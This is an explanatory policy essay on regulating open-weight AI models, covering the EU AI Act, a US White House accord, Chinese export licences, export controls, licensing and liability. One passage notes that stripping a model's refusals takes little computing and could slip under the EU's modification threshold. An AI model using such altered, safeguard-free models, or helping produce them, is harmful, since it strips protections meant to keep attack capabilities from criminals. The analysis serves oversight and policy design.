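Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement but not from the other two.

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. A research-only licence is not enough. The Act does not require the training code, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

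The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the line. One with 405 billion weights trained on the same text needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ and is well above it. (In models that use only some of their weights for each token, only those count.)

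Above the line, developers of open and closed models have the same duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Özcan and colleagues explain that a voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. Because open-weight developers can hardly monitor misuse, the code encourages them to focus on adding safeguards before release and warning the companies that build on their models.

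The rules for altered models have a gap. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model becomes legally responsible for it if the changes significantly affect its generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a large model's refusals takes far less computing, so someone could post a version without them and stay below that threshold, even if the change makes the model much more dangerous.

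Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers, including foreign companies that supply models in the EU. The threat of fines gives it more influence over a company with European customers than over one that posts a model file online and earns nothing in Europe.

### American policy and the White House accord

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024 and advised against restricting the models then. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, and recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act on it. The government's testing centre, CAISI, now does some of this monitoring. The report's advice was sensible when the best open-weight models were much weaker.

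President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, his administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which listed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" among its aims and let developers decide whether to publish their models. The plan also provided for evaluations and national security assessments, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy.

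On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of oversight.

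Neither Mascellino's account nor the long extracts in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mention open weights. Nothing in either requires a company to withhold weights, delay a release or test what others could turn a model into. A promise to monitor a deployed model means little once customers run their own copies, although an auditor could still ask before release whether the company had tested an altered version.

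The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Mascellino reports that the six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those standards could include a rule on testing open weights. But Amazon, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral did not sign the accord, so most companies with strong open-weight models would not have to follow such a rule.

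### China's automatic licences

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that in August 2026 the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Many people had noticed President Xi Jinping's call in July to encourage open source, but Webster points out that in the same speech Xi also asked for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to be secure and controllable. China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights.

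On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a more specific proposal to limit exports of 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, and invited comments until 15 November (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. It would require a licence to export AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws (Xie and Huang, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, state news agency Xinhua, 2026). Technology already public through open source or academic papers would be exempt.

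A ministry spokesperson explained how the limits would apply to AI models that need a licence:

| How a Chinese company supplies a restricted model abroad | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Publishes it as open source | A licence, which officials would grant automatically |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's machines | An ordinary licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | A licence, which could be automatic |
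| Sells access through an app or programming interface | Nothing |

A company would therefore face closer review for giving the weights to one foreign bank than for giving them to the whole world. This makes sense as industrial policy, since open releases win users for Chinese models, but much less sense as protection against misuse, one of the ministry's stated reasons. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript of the briefing, the spokesperson warned of harm if non-state groups obtained AI that generates attack code, but such groups can download an open model.

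The automatic licence still gives the government some control, because officials would know about a release in advance and could later stop approving releases automatically. Since 16 October, companies have also had to register any listed technology before exporting it, and MOFCOM asks them to name the recipient, destination and intended use. These questions suit a sale better than a public download, which has no single recipient.

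Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about three weeks after registration began, so the announcement did not end releases of strong open models. But K3.1 Pro is a general coding model that is also good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If officials decided that such a model contained restricted or banned technology, that decision would outweigh their general support for open source.

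### What export controls can reach

Export controls can do much more before a company publishes a model than afterwards:

| What a government controls | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Limits who can train a similar model | Limits who can run or retrain a large one |
| The weights | Can stop the developer from sending them abroad | Can't retrieve the copies |
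| The developer's own service | Can cut off foreign users | Users can switch to a copy elsewhere |
| The next model | Can require a licence for it | Can still require one |

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the clearest example, because people who download K3.1 Pro still need data-centre chips to run it. To be effective, the controls must also cover chips that people rent in other countries. They will do little about small models, which run on computers people already own.

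Export controls are poorly suited to restricting published model weights, because American rules generally exclude software and technology that are already public. The Biden administration followed this principle in January 2025, when it issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but not published ones. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

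Controls on software and data have worked far worse than controls on physical goods, according to Sherman (2026) in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. When the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, took them abroad and scanned the pages. Trillions of model weights would be too many to print, but people can copy them over the internet.

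On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two closed models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the order was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere.

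The episode shows how much control a government has over a closed model. With one letter, the US government stopped access to two of the world's strongest models, which it could not have done if Anthropic had published the weights. That control can also be imprecise, since American customers lost access too. The US and China disagree about whether foreign access to a hosted model is an export. The Commerce Department treated it as one, while China's commerce ministry says that selling such access is not.

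### Should developers need a licence to publish?

A government could require developers to get permission before they publish the most dangerous models. Nothing else would let a regulator stop a release that cannot be undone. Critics have several good objections, and how serious they are depends on the rule's scope.

Licensing could help the largest companies. A developer with hundreds of lawyers and safety staff can spend six months on an application, while a start-up might run out of money in that time. If only a few companies obtain licences, the government will have increased the concentration of power that open weights are meant to reduce. Microsoft and many other companies signed an open letter arguing that America's lead in AI would depend on a strong open ecosystem, not on a single frontier model.

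A narrow rule would do less damage. If only models that reached a danger threshold in tests after alteration needed a licence, the invented translation model and nearly everything else on Hugging Face would be exempt. But training gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold that covers five companies today could cover 50 organisations in a few years, including universities. A regulator would therefore need to process routine cases quickly.

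Licensing could also shift releases to other countries. If the United States blocked its own developers from releasing models, users would turn even more to Chinese open-weight models, and the danger would fall very little. This objection is strong when a foreign developer is ready to publish an equally capable model. It's weaker when the American model is clearly ahead, because delaying its release might give defenders several months before attackers have anything as good.

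Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under American law, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. The Supreme Court required such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, including quick decisions and prompt review by a court. Applied to models, they would also help small developers, because a regulator couldn't block a release by never answering.

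### One developer is enough

Voluntary restraint fails if one capable developer publishes. Suppose that six companies have similarly dangerous models and each is 80% likely to hold back. If they decide independently, the chance that all six hold back is only

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Even if everyone means well, a group whose members can each act alone will act more often than it should, because the person who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to act. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

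Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights private. By July, anyone could download an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect, because general benchmarks don't measure how useful a model is for making weapons, and Anthropic has never published the weights of any Claude model. But neither company had to show an outsider that its decision was right.

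Restraint by one developer still has some value. If the company with the strongest model keeps its weights private, defenders gain the time it takes a rival to catch up and release its own, which has recently been several months. The company loses some users and influence by doing so, and it can't expect its rivals to wait too.

The alternative is an agreement among governments. At a Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public, but their declaration didn't address the most advanced models. The United States and Britain did not sign. A narrow agreement on attack tools may have better prospects, because American and Chinese officials both have reason to fear criminals who use AI against hospitals and power grids. Xie and Huang quote the commerce ministry's spokesperson as supporting international dialogue on AI that spreads or escapes control. An agreement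 could begin with a common test for open releases, though each side would probably want to check the other's results.

### Who would test, and who would pay?

A developer knows its model best but has an interest in judging it safe to release. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the danger thresholds and test methods. Developers would then make a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence. Specialists in biology, chemistry and infrastructure would help write the tests. Where the tests require secret information, the institutes could work with security agencies and publish guidance without revealing the details.

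The institutes have different priorities, however. In 2025 Britain's concentrated on the most advanced models, while Singapore's seemed more interested in particular applications. A developer could take its model to the most lenient country unless all countries accepted a common minimum standard. The institutes of rival countries may also distrust one another, which is an argument for testing methods that others can repeat.

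Somebody has to pay for this testing. When OpenAI tested whether it could make gpt-oss dangerous, it assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. A leading developer can afford a test on that scale, but a volunteer project probably can't. The accord's signatories will each hire their own auditor, who may hesitate to fail a client. A public institute could instead choose the auditor and charge developers according to how much computing they used for training. Small projects would then pay little, and no developer could pick a friendly auditor.

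Özcan and colleagues also expect developers to pay for running sandboxes and vetted downloads. That is fair when a company profits from the model, but the expense gives companies another reason to choose either full publication or full secrecy. Governments could pay for access by universities and small security teams, which would otherwise depend on the developer's generosity. Few developers test their open-weight models as thoroughly as the RAND report recommends, so even a modest public budget could help.

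### When the model is already public

Suppose a developer publishes a model in January and a tester discovers in March that it can attack hospital systems. Tse and colleagues would move the model to the red zone, but they acknowledge that it would be too late to suspend the release. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that would not affect copies that other people already have.

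Hospitals need the warning first, along with the details to repair the flaws. If the tester announces the danger before hospitals are ready, more criminals may download the model. Hosting sites can then remove copies and look for altered versions, and companies that rent out large models can check who their customers are. Tse and colleagues say these checks become the main remaining means of control, but note that people who upload altered versions don't reliably keep the original licence's restrictions on use.

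Investigators can also learn from misuse of closed models. If criminals try a new kind of fraud on a company's own service, they are probably trying it on downloaded models too, where nobody can see them. Tse and colleagues want developers and hosts to warn each other about such misuse. A company that sells closed models may not want to help its open-weight competitors, so governments might need to require companies to share these warnings.

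Someone who alters a published model and uses it to cause harm is responsible for that harm, but may be impossible to find. Nobody has settled whether the original developer is responsible too. Making the developer pay for every misuse would end most open releases, including harmless ones. A court could more reasonably ask whether the developer tested what its model could do once altered, and whether it published the model despite the results.
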